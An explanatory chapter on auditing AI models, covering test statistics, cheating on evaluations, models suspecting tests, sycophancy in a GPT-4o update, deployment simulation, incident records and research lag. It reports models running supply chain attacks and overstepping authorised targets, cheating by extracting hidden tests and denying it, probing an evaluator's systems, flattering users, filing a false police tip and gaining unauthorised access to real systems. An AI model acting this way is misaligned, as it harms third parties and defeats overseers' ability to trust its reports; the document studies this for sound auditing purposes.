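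Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. It gives no run counts, but the smallest equal number of runs that fits the first two percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks and 3. With 48 runs each, two models with the same underlying rate would produce a gap that large only about 0.6% of the time, so Astra's increase exceeds sampling error. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 may not, because 3 attacks against 0 would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. That difference would need roughly 96 runs per model to be convincing.

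The wording of the instructions mattered more than the model. OpenAI's card reports that, in AISI's tests for the launch, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%, with an interval of about 9% to 15%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%, with an interval of about 0.05% to 1.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% and the 29.2% evidently come from different runs or counting rules, so they shouldn't be combined. The sound conclusion is that, under the same ambiguous instructions, Astra overstepped more often than its predecessors.

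This also conflicts with the impression left by OpenAI's launch claim that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's test the models were tempted by a weakness planted in the test's own infrastructure, and in AISI's by the outside world. The two models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, and both differences are too large to be chance. An auditor who ran only one test would have reported a confident but wrong conclusion about how the models compare in general.

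AISI's December comparison used far fewer runs. It tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The intervals for the two Astra models' success rates extend down to 74% and 72%, so the test can't rank them by success rate. The median cost per successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

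The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if AISI had run Sol only five times, a split this clean would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. The success itself is harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected servers without first breaking in from outside, and that nobody was defending the network during the runs. More runs would not have revealed the router problem. AISI also left out a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra that an infrastructure fault cut short. That is reasonable for an unrelated fault, but counting the run as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to about 62%.

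### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's comparison

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o in 2025. The prompts covered suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). CCDH counted 63 harmful responses from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) describes the difference as "significantly more harmful responses".

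In the statistical sense, the difference isn't significant. The rates are 52.5% and 43.3%, a gap of 9.2 points, and the margin on that gap is

1.96 × √(0.525 × 0.475 ÷ 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 ÷ 120) ≈ 12.6 points

The data are consistent with GPT-5 being anywhere from about 3 points safer to 22 points less safe. Detecting a true gap of this size with 80% power would take about 460 prompts per model.

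That calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models answered the same prompts. A paired comparison looks only at the prompts on which the models differed, and could support the finding if there were few of them. If only GPT-5 failed 18 prompts and only GPT-4o failed 7, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If the models differed on 40 or 50 prompts, the same gap of 11 would be weak evidence. Readers therefore need the results for each prompt. Repeating each prompt several times would also help, because a chatbot can give a harmful answer once and a safe one the next time.

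In the same study, CCDH found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its responses, against 9% for GPT-4o, a gap too large to be explained by sampling. But the gap may largely reflect a tendency to end answers with an offer to do more, whatever the subject. To show that it is a safety problem, the auditor would have to score what the model offered.

CCDH published its finding eleven days after the October 3 update. In *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, OpenAI reports results from its own test on a set of difficult conversations. The share of acceptable answers about mental health rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6% for the October version, and the share on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. If CCDH ran its prompts before the update, its result describes a version that ChatGPT users no longer had by the time CCDH published.

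### When the model cheats

A capability score means little if the model cheated to get it. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to use its submissions on one task to learn about hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness.

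METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
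| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with tasks it never did. Discarding the attempts left several of the longest tasks with no data, which is why the interval becomes so wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. That may well be right, but it means the outside test relied partly on the company's numbers.

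Cheating seems to be common. AISI tested five models on its hacking exercises, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Comparing every pair of models takes ten tests, and each test at the usual 5% level adds to the chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by ten gives a stricter threshold of 0.5%. By that standard GPT-5.4 cheated more than Mythos Preview, but the differences among the three OpenAI models are not significant, and neither is the difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. The uncertainty is larger if the 475 runs were repeated attempts at fewer exercises.

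GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded, but in AISI's tests it cheated no more often than GPT-5.4. METR and AISI used different tasks, and METR thinks the wording of instructions influences the rate, so a cheating rate applies only to a model on a particular set of tasks.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI uses an automated monitor that reads every action in a run, and tested it on cheating that people had found. Because the monitor still misses cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds. AISI staff also read transcripts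 before publishing a capability result.

An auditor with less staff can follow the same pattern, but has to put the rule for counting cheating in the plan before the first run. People then review every successful run on the hardest tasks, where one false success moves the result most. The report gives the score twice, with cheating counted as failure and as success. If the two scores are close, cheating doesn't affect the conclusion. Unsolvable tasks need special attention. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible, and the model given that task ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Securely isolating the test machines therefore protects other people as well as the score.

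### When the model suspects a test

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, or worse if it thinks the situation is a harmless exercise. OpenAI's card recommends treating such a result much like a score on a benchmark the model had already seen in training.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a test that AISI described in December, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Other developers' models also voice this suspicion. Apollo found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at the xhigh setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%.

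A model's suspicion that it is being tested shows most clearly in its written reasoning, which ordinary customers often can't see in full. A model may also be suspicious without writing it down, as results from Anthropic's activation-reading tool suggested. When AISI prompted models to distinguish its test scenarios from real deployment data, every model it tried could do so reliably. This shows that models can notice a test, but not that they do so unprompted.

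Auditors can check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the results by separating out the tasks where it voiced that suspicion. In OpenAI's rerun of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol on the full set, and 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced such awareness. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage there, although unstated suspicion might.

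Splitting the runs no longer works when a model voices suspicion about as often as Mythos 5.2. If it does so in 96% of 500 runs, only 20 are left, and no failures in 20 runs rules out only failure rates above about 14%. The alternative is to make the test more convincing, which is why OpenAI started from real past sessions instead of invented scenarios. Even so, the awareness rates in its simulation were several times higher than in the original sessions.

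A model's suspicion that a test is fake doesn't always excuse bad behaviour in it. Astra often considered that AISI's simulated internet might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of what it would do outside the test. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated and then gone out of scope. A model that is often wrong about what is real can do the same harm as one that ignores the difference. AISI is running further experiments to test how much the belief influences Astra's actions.

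Apollo also had only three days with Astra, two of them with high-volume access to a version that showed its reasoning. It concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. This applies even to the 17 false labels in 10,000 runs, a figure with a very narrow margin of error.

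## Evidence from real use and incidents

A test covers only the situations its designer thought of, and only as many as the auditor can run. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of including one. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would give about 100 such answers a day. Real users may also come back for weeks, while a test conversation usually ends after a set number of turns.

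Models can also tell most tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. For each of six kinds of traditional evaluation, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, but it gave that label to only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions.

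Several kinds of record survive from real use:

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | The company | What the model wrote, and how often | What happened to the user afterwards |
| Complaints and feedback | The company, unless users post them | Faults that users notice and dislike | Faults that users enjoy or never notice |
| Abuse reports | Published by the company | Misuse that the company caught | Misuse it missed or chose not to publish |
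| Incident lists | Researchers and nonprofits | Kinds of failure that have happened | How common they are |
| Court filings | The court, mostly in public | Single cases in detail, sometimes with internal records | Cases that nobody brought |

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes some of the hacking campaigns that the company detected and stopped over six months. It is good evidence of what attackers try, but not of how much the company misses. In 25 of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived people about it. Court filings need the most caution, because each gives one side's allegations. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI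 calls the suit "completely without merit".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the best-documented fault to surface in use. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users to please them. The model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

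The problem came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and highly rated answers become more likely. The balance between the signals affects how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings probably made the shift worse.

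Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers who had spent time with the model said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' concerns and decided to launch.

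OpenAI didn't announce the ChatGPT update because it expected the change to be subtle. CNN (2025) reported that users then shared screenshots and anecdotes of ChatGPT's over-the-top praise. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from usage, internal signals and feedback that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

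Reporting by the New York Times conflicts with OpenAI's account on whether sycophancy was flagged before release. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said the winning version, called HH internally, did well in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone then judged HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts agree that the user trial outweighed the testers' doubts.

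The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery, so a larger one would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A search through complaints might also have missed the problem, because some warnings came from delighted users. In March, a month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

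Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have had a test for sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he also asked what such a test would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem.

### What an outsider could have seen

An outside auditor could have caught the change only by already running a set of test questions in ChatGPT. The faulty version was in wide use for only about four days, so an auditor who started after the first newspaper reports would have had almost no time to collect answers before it disappeared. A suitable test would be to describe bad plans, ask for an opinion and count how often the chatbot endorsed them. If the old version endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 30%, about 60 prompts on each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by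 the formula for comparing two versions. Running those prompts would take an afternoon.

An outside auditor could not have seen the new reward signal, the A/B results or the testers' notes, or learned how many vulnerable people had received the flattering answers. Even now, the explanation of the cause rests on what OpenAI published and what its employees told reporters. OpenAI's account was frank for a company describing its own mistake. The company promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, and to let behavioural faults block a launch. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces its updates, but only someone with access to its launch decisions can check whether behavioural faults block a launch.

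The New York Times also concluded that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening" (quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*), even though the conversations took place on OpenAI's own service.

### Studying conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, so a company can't simply hand its logs to an auditor. It can, however, let software do the reading and show people only totals. A cautious procedure works like this:

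1. Software deletes names, addresses, account numbers and similar details.
2. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary without personal details, such as "user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine".
3. Software groups summaries that are close in meaning, which is called clustering.
4. The company discards every group that comes from fewer than a set number of people, say 50.
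5. A model writes a label for each remaining group, and staff or auditors see only the labels and sizes.

Even with names deleted, a story can identify the person telling it. The minimum in step 4 has to count people, not conversations, since one person may have had 200 conversations about the same divorce. The summary in step 2 also has to describe the chatbot's answer. If it records only that a user discussed a business idea, clustering won't show that the chatbot praised a terrible one.

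The minimum group size protects users but hides rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times in a million, and step 4 will delete those cases. It would take five million conversations to expect 50 cases, and even then the count would be below 50 about half the time.

When the auditor already suspects a particular failure, a better method is to have the company run a query. The auditor writes the question, the grading instructions, the dates and the sampling rule, and the company runs the query on its own computers and returns the counts. A small count can be useful even without an exact figure. For example, "fewer than 50 cases in five million conversations" means a rate below 1 in 100,000, if the grader is reliable.

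Repeated queries can leak information about individuals. If an auditor asks how many users in a town discussed an illness and gets 51, then asks the same question excluding users over 80 and gets 50, the answers reveal that one user over 80 discussed it. The company can prevent this by refusing queries that overlap too closely or by adding a little random noise to each count.

The larger weakness is that the developer decides which conversations to include, runs the software and reports the results. OpenAI's study of its own traffic, by Williams and colleagues, used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It also left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The exclusions are reasonable on privacy and engineering grounds, but people with embarrassing or dangerous questions may well choose Temporary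 Chats, which the published rates don't cover.

A company can also miss incidents unintentionally. Anthropic's search of its records for cybersecurity incidents overlooked some transcripts, which came to light only while staff were assembling material for METR. In August, these transcripts revealed an incident from January, and the company widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Having to show its records to an outsider improved the company's own search.

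Auditors can test how well a company counts conversations by adding some themselves. They could ask 60 volunteers with ordinary accounts to use an unusual phrase in a conversation, then ask the company how many users mentioned it that week. If the answer is far below 60, the company's search doesn't cover everything the company says it does. This test checks for missing records, but not whether the company graded the rest fairly. To check the grading, somebody independent would still need to read a small sample of conversations on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

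### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will give bad answers. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write that answer instead. A grading model counts the bad answers, and their share is the forecast. After release, OpenAI measures real conversations in the same way and compares the result with the forecast. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on past coding tasks uses the same idea.

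Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real traffic.

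The forecasts correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 (92%) of the 13 comparable cases where its real rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven (54%). With only 13 cases, the forecasting method's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

Williams and colleagues also tested a simpler forecast for GPT-5.4, that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Deployment Simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average, so their preregistered hypothesis that it would be more accurate failed. They point out that it was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. That comparison favours their method, because a forecast of no change is always wrong where a large change happened,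 and nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much.

The method's largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The method's best result involved the same behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated review of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. So the method can reveal a new fault and still badly misjudge how common it will be. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools respond. They estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

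OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also replaces only one answer per conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. Replaying could therefore show a new model flattering a user in a single reply, but not how its own flattery would draw someone in over several weeks. Someone would also have to check for flattery, and the 19 categories in a companion study include emotional reliance but none called sycophancy.

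### Whether outsiders can use it

Nobody outside OpenAI has its logs, but the companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose participants got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 of them, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in each, and compared the rates of bad answers with those in OpenAI's real traffic.

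| | Recent OpenAI conversations | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use them | OpenAI | Anyone |
| Average error of the forecast rate | 1.75 times | 2.44 times |
| Main gap | Excludes business, API and Temporary Chat traffic | Old, short and rarely about tasks for agents |

The averages come from Williams and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Individual forecasts can be much less accurate. Across Sheahan and Carroll's five models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

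Without the models' full reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely linked to agents, such as misrepresenting finished work, than for the others. This is unsurprising, because two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

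OpenAI ran the WildChat conversations through the full set of safeguards around its deployed models, but an auditor using the API doesn't get all of these safeguards. WildChat has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it.

An outsider can still use the method to compare models on ordinary conversations. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. For the 11 models also ranked by Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 was grading some of OpenAI's own models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. An auditor should use a judge from a company that isn't in the comparison and claim no more than a rough ranking.

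### Reports without a count of uses

A list of incidents proves that a failure can happen. It can't show how often the failure happens, or whether a new model is worse than the old one, unless somebody also counts how much people used each model. Suppose users report harmful answers from two models over the same three months:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 180 |
| Conversations | 40 million | 90 million |
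| Reports per million conversations | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The newer model has 50% more reports than the older one, but its report rate is one third lower. The lower rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models had the same rate, the newer one would account for about 208 of the 300 reports, with a standard deviation of 8, but it accounts for 180.

The newer model's lower rate of reported failures could still mislead in two ways. First, people may report a smaller share of its failures, perhaps because newspapers have lost interest. If users reported 1 in 100 of the older model's failures and 1 in 200 of the newer one's, the newer model would have the higher real rate, at 400 failures per million conversations against 300. Second, total conversations may be the wrong thing to count. If the reports all concern advice about suicide, and each model had one million conversations on that subject,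 the rates are 120 reports per million for the older model and 180 for the newer one. An auditor should therefore ask the company for the number of relevant conversations, and treat a comparison of reports as provisional until they can confirm it from the logs.

For the typical behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Comparing an old model's last week with a new one's first could therefore show a rise or fall that has little to do with the change of model.

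Some company disclosures do include a denominator. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). That is about 1 in 47,000 runs, if each incident came from a single run. The count of three was too low, because the January incident was not found until August. The organisations had not noticed the intrusions, so a list built from victims' reports would have contained none of them.

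### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A company can take months to find an incident in its own records, even when it is looking for one. On July 18, 2026, in an internal test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

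Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but the police would have had no way to know that. The site's records list the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

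Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notice to October 8, the day Anthropic and the police met. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it, 81 days in total.

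After the disclosure, the White House said that it now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* in The Business Times. A notification rule could have shortened the delay here by at most nine days, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found.

Anthropic had begun reviewing its transcripts on July 23, five days after the tip. According to ITmedia, the review started with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access and only later included tests that visited live websites. The evidence was in Anthropic's records throughout, where an outside auditor with only an API key could not have found it. The police also had evidence, but nobody there knew about the tip until Anthropic told them, and its author had left the name and contact fields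 blank.

Outsiders sometimes find traces of such behaviour. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce detected a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website.

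Anthropic stopped the test that produced the tip and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It has also introduced measures to detect and block such behaviour, and Search Engine Journal reports that they stopped every known case when Anthropic tried them. Those cases are the easiest to stop, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Anthropic's report doesn't measure how often agents behave this way elsewhere or announce any change to web access in its customer products.

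An auditor who reviews a company's incident records should therefore ask when each incident happened and when the company found it. The gap was ten weeks for the false tip, about three months for the earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, and about seven months for the January incident. If a company usually takes that long to find incidents, a clean record for the last quarter is weak evidence that none happened.

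## Whether fast releases reduce scrutiny of earlier models

Developers have often released a newer model by the time anyone finds a fault in the previous one. Many customers stay with the older model for months because they have built a product on it, so its faults still affect them. Nobody has established whether outsiders keep looking for faults in a model after a newer one is released.

There are three main hypotheses about how fast releases affect scrutiny of earlier models. The displacement hypothesis is that testers have limited time and their readers want results on the newest model, so they test the older one less once its successor appears. The delay hypothesis is that researchers keep testing the older model but publish after its successor comes out, when few people will act on the results. The comparison hypothesis is that each release gives testers a reason to rerun the older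 model as a baseline, so frequent releases lead to more testing of it.

More than one of these effects may occur. For example, researchers could compare an older model with a new one often in the two weeks after the new model's launch, then pay the older model almost no attention. The remedy depends on which effect is strongest. If displacement is strongest, faults in older models go undiscovered and someone needs to fund more testing. If delay is strongest, researchers do find the faults, but they need to publish sooner and the developer needs to respond.

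### How quickly models get a successor

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model stayed at the top of the capabilities index of Epoch AI for about a year. OpenAI's o1 has had the next-longest lead, at just over three months. For an auditor, the time until the same company replaces a model matters more than who leads. Epoch AI's release dates give these intervals for two companies' main models:

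| Model | Released | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 49 |

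The median interval is 73 days. The table leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, a specialised coding model. Including it would make OpenAI's intervals even shorter.

Counts of all releases are much higher than counts of flagship models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, lists 338 releases from January 2025 to October 2026, or about 15 a month. The list includes small versions, previews and open-weight models from many companies, most of which no auditor would need to examine. Segreto's personal newsletter, *The Release Clock*, counts only flagship models, with 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026.

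Segreto also argues that release frequency matters little unless each release is a real improvement. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, they gain less than 3 points in 73 days. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.8 points above Opus 4.6, and the uncertainty range on each score is more than 10 points wide. A superseded model may therefore be nearly as good as its replacement, and a customer whose product works has little reason to switch quickly.

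### Evaluation lag in medical research

Evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) made the largest measurement of it in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for papers on language models from January 2023 to June 2026 and collected 11,628 records. For 5,775 of these, software identified the newest model named in the title or abstract and measured the time from its release to the paper's publication. The average lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in spring 2026.

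Some of that rise is automatic. A model family that gets no new versions grows one quarter older every quarter, so the lag in papers about it grows even if researchers never change their habits. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if researchers had kept to the mix of models they studied in 2023, the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Researchers did move to newer models, but this offset only 56% of that increase.

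Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, tested the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review) tested one released three months earlier. Only 58 trials named a model, and 36 of them (62%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 73%) tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. A family counts as discontinued if its developer had released no new version since the end of 2023, so some of these models may still have been available.

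These figures probably overstate the lag, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues treat "GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT" as one family. That family accounts for 2,070 records, with a median lag of eight quarters. ChatGPT has run on newer models since 2023, so a 2026 paper whose abstract mentions only "ChatGPT" would apparently count as a study of GPT-3.5. Randomised trials may be especially prone to this error, since half of those that named a model gave no version or access date in the title or abstract. The lag still seems to be growing, but more slowly than the headline rate of 0.33 quarters per quarter. The rate was 0.24 among papers that named a family still receiving new versions, a group that excludes GPT-3.5.

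Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the age of the models in trials to researchers' choices, not to slow research. Among studies of model families still under development, trials lagged no more than other designs. But this comparison includes only 22 trials, and the method obscures the delay it is meant to detect. It counts a paper that names GPT-4 as testing the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if the researchers tested a much older one. A trial that started in 2023 with a then-current model could also end up in the discontinued group because it took two years. Separating choice from delay would require the date each trial started testing.

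### Distance from the best available model

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the AI models tested in research papers trailed the best available ones in capability, which a model's age does not directly show. The study searched OpenAlex, a general index of research, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and used a language model to identify the 18,574 that tested named AI models. For the 12,668 papers it could score, it used Epoch AI's index to compare the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points and grew by 4.07 points a year.

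At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a gap of 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. However, only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full state when testing took place, and the two had to estimate the date for most of the rest. For the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Researchers who record their dates may also be more careful to use current models, so the smaller gap may not be typical either. The direction of the result is the same in both groups, but its size depends heavily on the estimated dates.

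The gap also reflects a model's tier, not just its age. A researcher who tested GPT-4o mini when the full GPT-4o was available was behind the frontier but was still examining a current product that many people used. Gringras and Salahshoor call this "tier lag" and track it separately. A study of a cheap new model shouldn't count as a study of an old one when assessing whether older models get less scrutiny.

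An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the model tested. A reader could easily mistake a result about an old model for one about the current model. The old model has had some scrutiny, but people who use it may not realise that the finding applies to the model they use.

The two studies support each other less than their similar conclusions suggest. *Frontier Lag* includes 6,108 medical papers, so the two collections probably overlap. Gringras and Salahshoor also note that the studies use different measures and that neither replicates the other.

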